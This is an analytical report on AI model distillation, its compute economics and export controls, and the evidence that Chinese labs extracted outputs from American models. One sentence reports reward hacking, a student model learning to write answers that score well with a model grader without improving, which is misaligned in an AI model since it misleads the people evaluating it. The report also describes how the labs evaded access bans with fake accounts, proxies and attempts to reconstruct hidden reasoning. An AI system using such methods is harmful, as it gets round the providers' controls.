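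### Early effects on data centers

Sellers and banks reacted faster than governments. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Chosun Biz report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Banks put loans on hold, and some operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. None of this required BIS to investigate anyone. A bank that has lent money for a data center has reason to act even without proof of a violation, because losing the data center's main tenant is enough to threaten the loan.

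AIAIAI.FYI reports a SemiAnalysis figure of $12.58 billion in lost or postponed cloud business. The figure combines delays with cancellations, which have very different consequences. It may also include more than the loss of Chinese customers, because the country licenses apply to chips for any buyer in the five countries that lacks an American parent company. A halted order for a Malaysian bank could count as well.

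Some data center operators in Asia are already approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) suggests that the curbs could free chips and data center space for Anthropic and OpenAI in the short term. He also points out that a lot of other computing power came up for rent at the same time. Anthropic handed back chips, and SpaceX cut its rents for Blackwell chips by nearly 30 percent. The recent fall in rental prices is therefore poor evidence of how many Chinese customers have left.

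The operators' next contracts will be more informative. An operator that finds an American tenant for five years has little reason to take Chinese customers back, even if BIS later loosens the rule. But if it can't find a tenant, its half-empty building and unpaid loan give it a strong reason not to look closely at the next company that wants 5,000 chips.

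## How distillation works and how much ability it transfers

To distill an American model, a developer can buy a very large set of its answers through an API and stay far below the remote-access rule's limit on computing power. How much this weakens chip controls depends on how much ability the student model gains from the teacher's answers. Experiments so far suggest that distillation can save a lab much of the work in the later stages of training, but far less of the computing needed to train the base model.

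### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a good model might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 9 percent and Melbourne 1 percent. An ordinary training text contains only "Canberra". A student model trained on all three probabilities also learns that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, and this extra information accumulates over many examples.

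Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name. They convert the scores z into probabilities with a setting called temperature, T:

p(a) = exp(z(a) / T) ÷ Σ exp(z(b) / T), summed over all tokens b

At T = 1 these are the model's normal probabilities. A higher temperature evens them out, so the unlikely options have more influence on the student. At T = 2, the 90, 9 and 1 percent in the example become about 70, 22 and 7 percent.

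Both models then process the same text, and after each token a program adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

L = −(1 − λ) log s(y) − λT² Σ t(a) log s(a)

The first term is the ordinary training loss, where y is the actual next token in the text and s(y) is the student's probability for it at T = 1. The second term compares the teacher's probabilities t(a) with the student's s(a), both at temperature T, and is smallest when the two match. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the terms. The factor T² compensates for higher temperatures weakening the second term's effect on the weights.

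Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, its errors fell to 74. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set, having learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network had assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

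This form of distillation needs the teacher's probability for every possible token, which in practice means having the teacher's weights. A company can do it with its own models, and anyone can do it with an open-weight model. It can't be done through commercial APIs because they don't expose these probabilities, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3.

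### Learning from text, reasoning and grades

Distillation now usually means something simpler. The developer writes or collects questions, sends them to the teacher, throws out bad answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining ones token by token. The loss is only the first term of the formula, with the teacher's text in place of human text. Any API makes this technically possible, although American providers' terms forbid customers from using the answers to build competing models.

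A reasoning model writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. A student model trained on this working, known as a reasoning trace, can learn to imitate the method as well as the answer. Providers usually hide the trace from API customers or show them only a summary.

The teacher can also grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student learns from its highest-scoring answers, so something has to score them. A simple program can do this for mathematics and code by checking the result. For tasks that no such program can check, such as essays, a customer can use the teacher to grade through an ordinary API.

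| Form | What the student learns from | Does an API permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probability for every possible next token | No, this needs the teacher's weights |
| Text answers | Finished answers | Yes, technically |
| Reasoning traces | The teacher's working as well as its answer | Only in part, if the provider hides or summarizes the working |
| Grading | The teacher's scores for the student's own answers | Yes, technically, but it takes a great many requests |

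Grading has attracted attention because reinforcement learning is now so important. The analyst Ben Thompson argued that distillation now takes place during reinforcement learning and matters more as a result. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert replies that he thinks the strongest models are too expensive to use as graders at that scale, and that their grades are too messy to help much.

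DeepSeek's published figures support this. The company trained R1-Zero, one version of its reasoning model, for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or 5.3 million answers in total (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, but the entire campaign it describes involved about 150,000 exchanges, enough to grade under 3 percent of that many answers. DeepSeek also found that when the grader is itself a model, a student can learn to write answers that score well without being better. It therefore used its own model-based grader for general helpfulness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

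### From copied style to copied skill

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested a belief common among developers that year, that they could cheaply reproduce ChatGPT by fine-tuning an open model on its answers. The fine-tuned models, called students, had 1.5 to 13 billion weights and were trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data. In blind comparisons, human raters judged about 70 percent of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the students were no better than before fine-tuning, and on some they were worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organized answers that were often wrong, and the raters had missed the errors.

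Two other results from that study have held up well. After imitating ChatGPT on about 6,000 examples of one type of factual question, the student came close to ChatGPT's performance on that type. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding more ChatGPT answers did.

In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. R1 produced most of the examples, which included reasoning traces and averaged about 5,400 tokens each. For comparison, DeepSeek trained one of the same base models, with 32 billion weights, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a test of graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and a programming test (LiveCodeBench).

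| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored within about 10 points of its teacher on all three tests. It also clearly beat the same base model trained by long, compute-intensive trial and error, so copying a good reasoner worked better for a small model. However, DeepSeek had advantages that an API customer lacks. It owned the teacher, could see every reasoning trace in full, and could keep only the traces that led to correct answers.

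The same month, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) showed how little data such a student needs. The researchers collected traces for 59,000 questions from a Google Gemini model that still displayed its reasoning, and selected 1,000 that were hard and varied. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. Its AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, and to 56.7 percent when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. The teacher scored 60.0 percent, which is one more correct answer on the 30-problem exam.

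Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial further gain, and only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 selected solutions were correct. So few examples, with so many errors, can't have taught the student much mathematics. The base model had probably already learned the mathematics from the trillions of tokens in its original training, and the traces taught it to use that knowledge by checking its work and starting again. This would also explain why the results differ so much from those of 2023, when base models were much weaker and ChatGPT's short answers contained little reasoning to imitate.

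### What decides how much a student gains

Later experiments confirm that students, at least small ones, learn much more from traces than from answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 0.76 percent before training, 3.43 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on traces. On MATH, a harder set, it scored 11.25 percent after training on questions and answers alone and only 12 to 16 percent after training on traces. Some of the jump on GSM8K probably came from learning to present an answer in the expected form, since a score below 1 percent on school problems suggests that the model's original outputs weren't real attempts at solving them. Training on summaries of the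 reasoning also helped, but less than training on full traces.

Larger students ended up with higher scores in DeepSeek's experiment but improved less in *Beyond Imitation* (2026). That study trained students to match a teacher's probabilities and tested them on olympiad mathematics. Scores rose by 4.3 points for a student with 0.6 billion weights and by 2.6 points at 1.7 billion, did not change at 4 billion, and fell by 1 point at 8 billion. The 4-billion student still had plenty left to learn, since it solved only 48 percent of the problems. The two results are compatible because a stronger student starts with a higher score and has less to gain from a given teacher. *Rec-Distill* (2026) found a similar pattern in recommender systems, where distillation improved students of every size but small students still performed worse than large ones.

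*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study. The researchers, at Apple, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts how well a student will do. Their students learned from full probabilities during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, so the numbers don't carry over directly to distillation through an API. But three of their results bear on chip controls.

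First, improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse, because the teacher's predictions become harder for a weak student to imitate. Similarly, Lambert reports that in practice the leading open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. A company that restricts access only to its best model may therefore prevent less distillation than it hopes.

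Second, distillation gives a better student model than ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training is at least as good. Distillation therefore helps a lab most when it is short of chips for the size of model it wants.

Third, if the compute used to train the teacher is counted, ordinary training always produces a better student than distillation with the same total compute. Distillation saves compute only when somebody needs the teacher anyway or has already trained it. A Chinese lab that distills an American model can save compute because the American developer has already trained the teacher.

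### Can a student pass its teacher?

In April 2026, a White House memorandum asserted that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

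A student model can outperform its teacher, as some did in Busbridge and colleagues' study. In ordinary practice, this can also happen because the student learns from more than its teacher. Its developer can discard the teacher's wrong answers, add its own data, and continue training the student with reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from unfinished versions of Opus.

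A student can also learn from several teachers at once. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) had five leading models predict which parts of a text readers would pay attention to, then trained an 8-billion-weight student on their combined scores for 10,000 documents. The student matched the best single model on this task but scored slightly below the five combined. The task is very narrow, and cheap distillation has worked on narrow tasks since 2023. Matching a teacher on everything is much harder. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks, and notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse than their larger versions on questions that require recalling facts.

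### A worked example

The costs are easiest to see with a concrete case. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company counted 16 million exchanges that it attributed to three Chinese developers. Suppose that one lab had all of them, that each contains 10,000 tokens, and that every token costs $15 per million:

16 million × 10,000 = 1.6 × 10¹¹ tokens

1.6 × 10¹¹ × $15 ÷ 1 million = $2.4 million

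Now suppose that the lab fine-tunes a student that uses 32 billion weights per token, going through the data once. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token:

6 × 32 billion × 1.6 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3 × 10²² operations

To pretrain the same student on 15 trillion tokens, a typical amount, the lab would need

6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

The fine-tuning takes about 1 percent as much compute as the pretraining. On H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, it takes about 22,000 chip-hours, compared with 2 million for pretraining. With 757 H100s, the most a data center can supply to Chinese companies without a license, the lab could finish the fine-tuning in a little over a day, while pretraining would take nearly four months.

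These assumptions are all uncertain. Lambert thinks an exchange might contain up to 25,000 tokens, which would bring the cost to $6 million and the compute to 2.7 percent of pretraining. DeepSeek trained on its examples two or three times, and doing the same here would double or triple the compute. But many of the exchanges probably contain nothing worth training on, and customers usually pay less for the text they send than for the text they receive. No plausible combination of these assumptions makes the distilling itself expensive for a large AI lab. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to only about 4 billion tokens, a fortieth of the amount assumed here.

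The lab also saves the compute it would need to generate the text itself. If the teacher uses 100 billion weights per token and its chips run at 10 percent of their peak, generating 1.6 × 10¹¹ tokens takes about 90,000 H100-hours, several times more than training on them. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" for this reason. Olmo 3's developers used millions of chip-hours to produce training text, while a lab that buys text through an API doesn't need chips to generate it. But at $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumes for similar chips, 90,000 hours would cost $180,000, so a lab that pays $2.4 million for the text is mostly paying for a better teacher than it could run itself.

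### How far distillation replaces chips

Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself "requires access to advanced chips", so chip controls limit it too. The example suggests that the distilling step doesn't require such access, since a lab could find 22,000 chip-hours almost anywhere. But the argument largely holds for the steps before and after, because a lab can't easily find the compute to train a base model worth fine-tuning or to do the reinforcement learning that follows.

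A lab that trains on answers from another company's model still needs a capable base model. In the DeepSeek table, students trained on the same data perform very differently because their base models differ. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on two of its own smaller models, but saw no meaningful gains until it moved to larger ones. A lab without a strong base model can download one for free, as DeepSeek did for its six students, but it can only choose from those that others have published.

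Reinforcement learning is also hard to replace, because the student has to learn from its own attempts, which another company's model can't generate. The developer has to run the student millions of times to produce them, and this takes most of the compute. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours for R1's reinforcement learning and the data for it, nearly seven times as many as the fine-tuning in the example. That was only about 5 percent of the 2.8 million chip-hours used for the base model, but developers have since expanded reinforcement learning a great deal.

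People who build models disagree about how much a lab would lose without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, a company that also uses distillation, argues that the teacher's text only gives the student a start and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterward. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason without giving it examples from a teacher, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason without that start. However, DeepSeek says that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from a teacher.

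The Zyphra post also argues that distillation mainly replaces people. American companies spend billions of dollars on experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning, and Chinese labs get similar material from American models for much less. If they lost access, they could hire Chinese experts, which would be slower and more expensive but wouldn't require more chips. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also expects a temporary setback, worse for independent labs than for big technology companies with plenty of their own data. Teacher models are also available outside the American APIs. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* notes that the American company Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A Chinese lab can do the same with any open-weight model, and can also train its own model to match the teacher's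 full output probabilities.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab come close to the best models' general abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Its evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements contributed. People comparing GPT-5 with the much smaller GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only 56 percent of the time. The saving can be far greater on a single benchmark. The distilled Qwen models reached math scores that would otherwise have taken orders of magnitude more pretraining.

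IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. If distillation cuts the training compute Chinese labs need by a factor of three to five, the effective American advantage would fall to roughly three to five times, which would help explain why Chinese models trail by months instead of years. The real reduction is probably smaller, because American companies also distill, and they can use their own strongest models, including unreleased ones, with full probabilities and complete reasoning traces. Distillation also doesn't reduce the compute a lab needs to test new ideas or serve its customers.

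So distillation replaces some compute, but it works best for a lab that already has a lot of it. Chip controls and limits on distillation therefore support each other, as Anthropic maintains. Chip controls matter more, because a lab that lost most of its chips could make much less use of even the best teacher model, whereas one that lost access to its teacher models could find others or pay for human data.

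### A teacher that keeps moving

A distiller can only copy a model that outsiders can already use. Collecting the data can be very quick. Anthropic says that MiniMax, one of the three Chinese developers, redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Filtering the text, fine-tuning the student, and putting it through reinforcement learning and testing take longer. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 probably came too late to influence Kimi K3, though it may influence Moonshot's later models.

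The gap between American and Chinese models has both widened and narrowed. If distillation let Chinese labs catch up completely, the gap should shrink toward zero after each American release. SCSP, a Washington think tank, tracks it in an October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, using an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead was about 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and about 9 points that November. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. SCSP cautions that such scores can't be used to separate what Chinese labs learned from American models from what they worked out themselves.

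American companies can also limit what outsiders distill by offering their strongest models only to selected customers, or by using them only internally to train the next generation. Distillers would then have to learn from models the companies had already surpassed, but the companies would give up sales while they held a model back.

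## The evidence that Chinese developers distill American models

Some Chinese researchers say in their papers that they trained models on the answers of American ones, so there is little doubt that this happens. The dispute is over whether China's leading labs do it secretly and on a large scale, and how much of their progress it explains. Most of the evidence on those points comes from American companies and government agencies, which have published totals and conclusions but little of the underlying material.

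### Papers, patents and job notices

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 17 November 2026). Chinese companies have written software to automate distillation, and specialist workers prepare the material for training smaller domestic models.

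Some of the papers describe in detail how researchers used American models. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers wrote that they had trained smaller Qwen models on non-Chinese examples written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o, after improving and scoring those examples. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using plans written by GPT-4o to help train a small model to coordinate programming agents. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had also trained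 Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

These papers are the best evidence that the practice exists, because the researchers had no reason to invent it and anyone can read what they wrote. They are much weaker evidence of its scale. Ten thousand examples is the scale of a research project, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the Meituan paper appeared. A company secretly collecting millions of answers from the latest Claude model would be unlikely to publish a paper about it. The Alibaba paper is the most significant of the three because Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the largest campaign.

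In these documents, the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. It doesn't tell companies to distill American models, and a firm that makes factory software could follow the advice by distilling a Chinese model.

### What the American companies reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected over 13 million of these, concentrating on coordinating software tools and on agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming job in many steps. Moonshot's 3.4 million covered similar work, along with data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.

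DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges. It asked Claude to reason through varied tasks and to grade answers against a list of criteria. It also asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks this was probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer users away from those subjects.

Later disclosures described distillation on a much larger scale. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic told senators in a letter of 10 June about almost 25,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba. In September, Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the figures for five of them.

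| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported later | Later average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| | | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | | |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
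| Xiaomi | | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

All the counts are minimums. Alibaba's two counts cannot simply be added because their periods overlap by more than a month. The growth since February could reflect more distillation, better detection or both. SCSP combined Anthropic's February and June disclosures to get 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, so its totals are not an independent check on Anthropic's numbers, which SCSP labels unverified allegations.

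In a February memo to the House Select Committee on China, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways" and had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they suspected of working for DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. Google's Threat Intelligence Group described attempts to extract Gemini's abilities and an increase in such attacks over the previous year. Just Security's summary doesn't connect the attempts on Gemini to any lab, but *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) counts Google among the three companies that blamed Chinese firms in February.

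All three compete with the labs they accuse. A memo from Fudan University (2026) points out that Anthropic also used its February announcement to argue for controls on chip exports to China. These interests are a reason to be wary of phrases like "industrial-scale" and of Anthropic's policy conclusions. They are a weaker reason to suspect that Anthropic made up the traffic, because it says it shares technical details with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities, some of whom could detect a fabrication.

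### Tracing an account to a lab

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs have to get access under another name. According to Anthropic, the labs bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. To find out who was behind the requests, Anthropic compared IP addresses, examined the metadata of each request, looked for shared infrastructure, and in some cases asked other companies whether they had seen the same actors.

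The resulting evidence varies in strength. The accounts linked to DeepSeek sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. This is good evidence that one operator controlled them, but that operator could have been a reseller. Anthropic also traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and matched Moonshot's request data to the public profiles of its senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. The timing adds only a little, because labs now release models so often that almost any burst of activity falls shortly before a launch. Anthropic also spotted the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which is stronger evidence.

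Even if the attribution is correct, the figure of 16 million is uncertain because it depends on how well Anthropic separated distillation requests from other traffic. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A programmer in Chengdu who wants help with a website has the same reason as Moonshot to use such a service. SCSP likewise warns that using a relay doesn't prove that a customer is distilling.

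Outsiders can check almost none of this. The February disclosure includes no logs and only one example prompt, which approximates the real ones. Anthropic could let an independent auditor examine a sample of requests and account data in confidence. Auditing even a few hundred accounts would do more to establish who was behind them than publishing another large total.

### Training, testing or ordinary work

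Every account that a Chinese-owned lab opens breaks Anthropic's terms, whatever the lab does with it. The lab's engineers might want to use Claude for coding or compare it with their own model, as American labs do with competitors' models before a launch.

The volume of requests does not separate these uses well. A coding agent sends a new request after nearly every step, so a busy programmer might generate 500 a day. At that rate, 300 programmers would reach MiniMax's 13 million in 87 working days. Alibaba's 151 million over three months would take about 4,600 programmers, which is not many for a company of its size. The June figures come to only 26 exchanges a day for each Alibaba-linked account, which is consistent with either a distiller spreading its requests thinly to avoid notice or 25,000 people using Claude normally.

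The content of the requests is better evidence. Requests from DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It's hard to think of a use for thousands of such texts except to train a model. The same goes for Moonshot's attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

Other requests are more ambiguous. In Anthropic's example, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anyone might write that once, but Anthropic says that variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. That pattern is consistent with collecting training data, but also with running a large evaluation or an app that adds the same instructions to every customer's question. Grading requests are ambiguous too, because a lab can use the scores to train its model or only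 to measure it.

According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of trade-press coverage of the September disclosures, the accused labs fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude, silently passed customers' requests on to it, and bought transcripts from resellers. A lab that answers its customers with Claude is reselling the service, and if it keeps the answers it also gets training examples. Anthropic would see the same request in either case, so its count could include resale that produced no training data. It would miss bought transcripts, because the lab sends no request that Anthropic could attribute to it. In China, Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) led with the charge that Chinese labs had passed their users' data to an American company.

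### Whether 150,000 exchanges matter

DeepSeek is the most famous of the accused labs, but it had by far the smallest total in February, at 150,000 exchanges. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, the total would be 1.5 billion tokens, which would cost about $22,500 at $15 per million.

A small set like this can still be useful. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 reasoning traces, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could teach a strong base model a way of setting out its reasoning, or how to sidestep political questions. But they could not account for DeepSeek's models as a whole. DeepSeek used more than five times as many examples just to distill R1 into smaller models, and the exchanges would have covered only a small fraction of the grading in R1's reinforcement learning. Anthropic also didn't say when DeepSeek sent the requests, so it is hard to link them to any particular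 model.

Anthropic's July figure covers two weeks and is 80 times the 150,000 exchanges that it attributed to DeepSeek in February. At the same length per exchange, the July exchanges would contain about 120 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the examples that DeepSeek generated with R1. If most of them were for training, distillation from Claude could have contributed much more to DeepSeek's later models than to its early ones. The February figure is therefore outdated as evidence that DeepSeek barely distills.

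### The American agencies' advisory

In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of covertly distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' development work.

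The advisory is more specific about the teacher models than the companies' statements are. It lists 12 for DeepSeek and 18 for Moonshot, and it describes StepFun using Claude and GPT models to improve its Step 4 model's coding. Intelligence agencies may have sources that no AI company has, but they don't reveal any here, and some of the advisory's details are wrong or at least carelessly worded.

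The agencies say that DeepSeek used the 12 models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the 12 include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the period the agencies give, and DeepSeek could not have used either to train R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies may have been thinking of DeepSeek's later updates to V3. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which is an odd example of extracting "restricted proprietary" abilities because it is one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

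The agencies' most important specific claim is that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably appeared too late for that. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days after the advisory, offers some support for the agencies. It covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and reports that one distillation case involved the company's Fable or Mythos class of models. But a lab can collect data from a model in June and not have time to use much of it in a model it releases in July.

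The advisory also acknowledges that MiniMax's engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for internal software development, and that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. Some of the traffic that American companies see from these labs therefore comes from employees' ordinary work.

### Inferring the teacher from the student

Researchers without access to logs can look for signs of distillation in the finished model. One crude sign is a model misidentifying itself, as when users found that DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, sometimes said it was ChatGPT. A more systematic method is to train a program to recognize each American model by its typical wording and layout, then check which of these models a Chinese model's answers resemble.

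This method needs nobody's cooperation and can show that one model influenced another, but not how. The teacher's answers may have reached the student through web pages, as DeepSeek says happened with its base model. A model can also inherit an American model's habits through another Chinese or open-weight model. Even a strong resemblance is poor evidence that much ability was transferred, because a student can copy a teacher's style without its skill, as Gudibande and colleagues found.

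A provider could run a better test when the suspected student model has open weights. Anthropic knows which answers it sent to the accounts it later banned. If a lab trained a model on those answers, the model should assign their exact wording a higher probability than it assigns to similar answers that Claude sent to other customers. The test can miss distillation, because later training weakens the signal and a lab can have another model rephrase the answers first. But a clear positive result would link particular exchanges to a particular model, which counting accounts can't do. Anthropic did not report such a test in its February disclosure.

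### The replies

None of the three labs that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Alibaba had not answered even the state-run Global Times (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). It didn't respond to Reuters in November either. Silence proves little, since a lawyer would probably advise it for any company facing possible sanctions.

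The Chinese government has said more. On 9 September, the day after the advisory, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), also in the Global Times, reports the spokesperson's argument that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American companies, so calling it an attack shows "a clear double standard". The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The article adds that the advisory offered no evidence, which is fair if evidence means something a reader could check.

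The reply is partly a denial and partly a defense, and the defense is more convincing. Chinese officials took a similar line in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters.

The charge of a double standard has some merit. In July the ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, an accusation that also appears in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Thinking Machines, for example, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot lets anyone download that model, while Anthropic forbids Chinese companies to use Claude. SCSP reasonably considers authorization the key distinction.

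American developers have also trained models on material without its owners' consent. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the mockery of Anthropic's February post. Five months earlier, the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, in a settlement covering roughly 500,000 works, to end a lawsuit by writers who accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries. This weakens Anthropic's moral complaint but has no bearing on what DeepSeek or Alibaba did.

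The law is less clear than either government suggests. Distillation is not illegal in itself, even where a provider's terms forbid it. Just Security notes that nobody has established whether a model's outputs can count as trade secrets, and suggests that using false accounts to get around access restrictions might make an easier legal case. Using stolen credit cards and API keys, which ClawBeat lists among the methods in the September disclosures, would make an even easier one.

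### How much the Chinese models owe to American ones

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the operations of Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side has published a measurement of how much distillation contributed.

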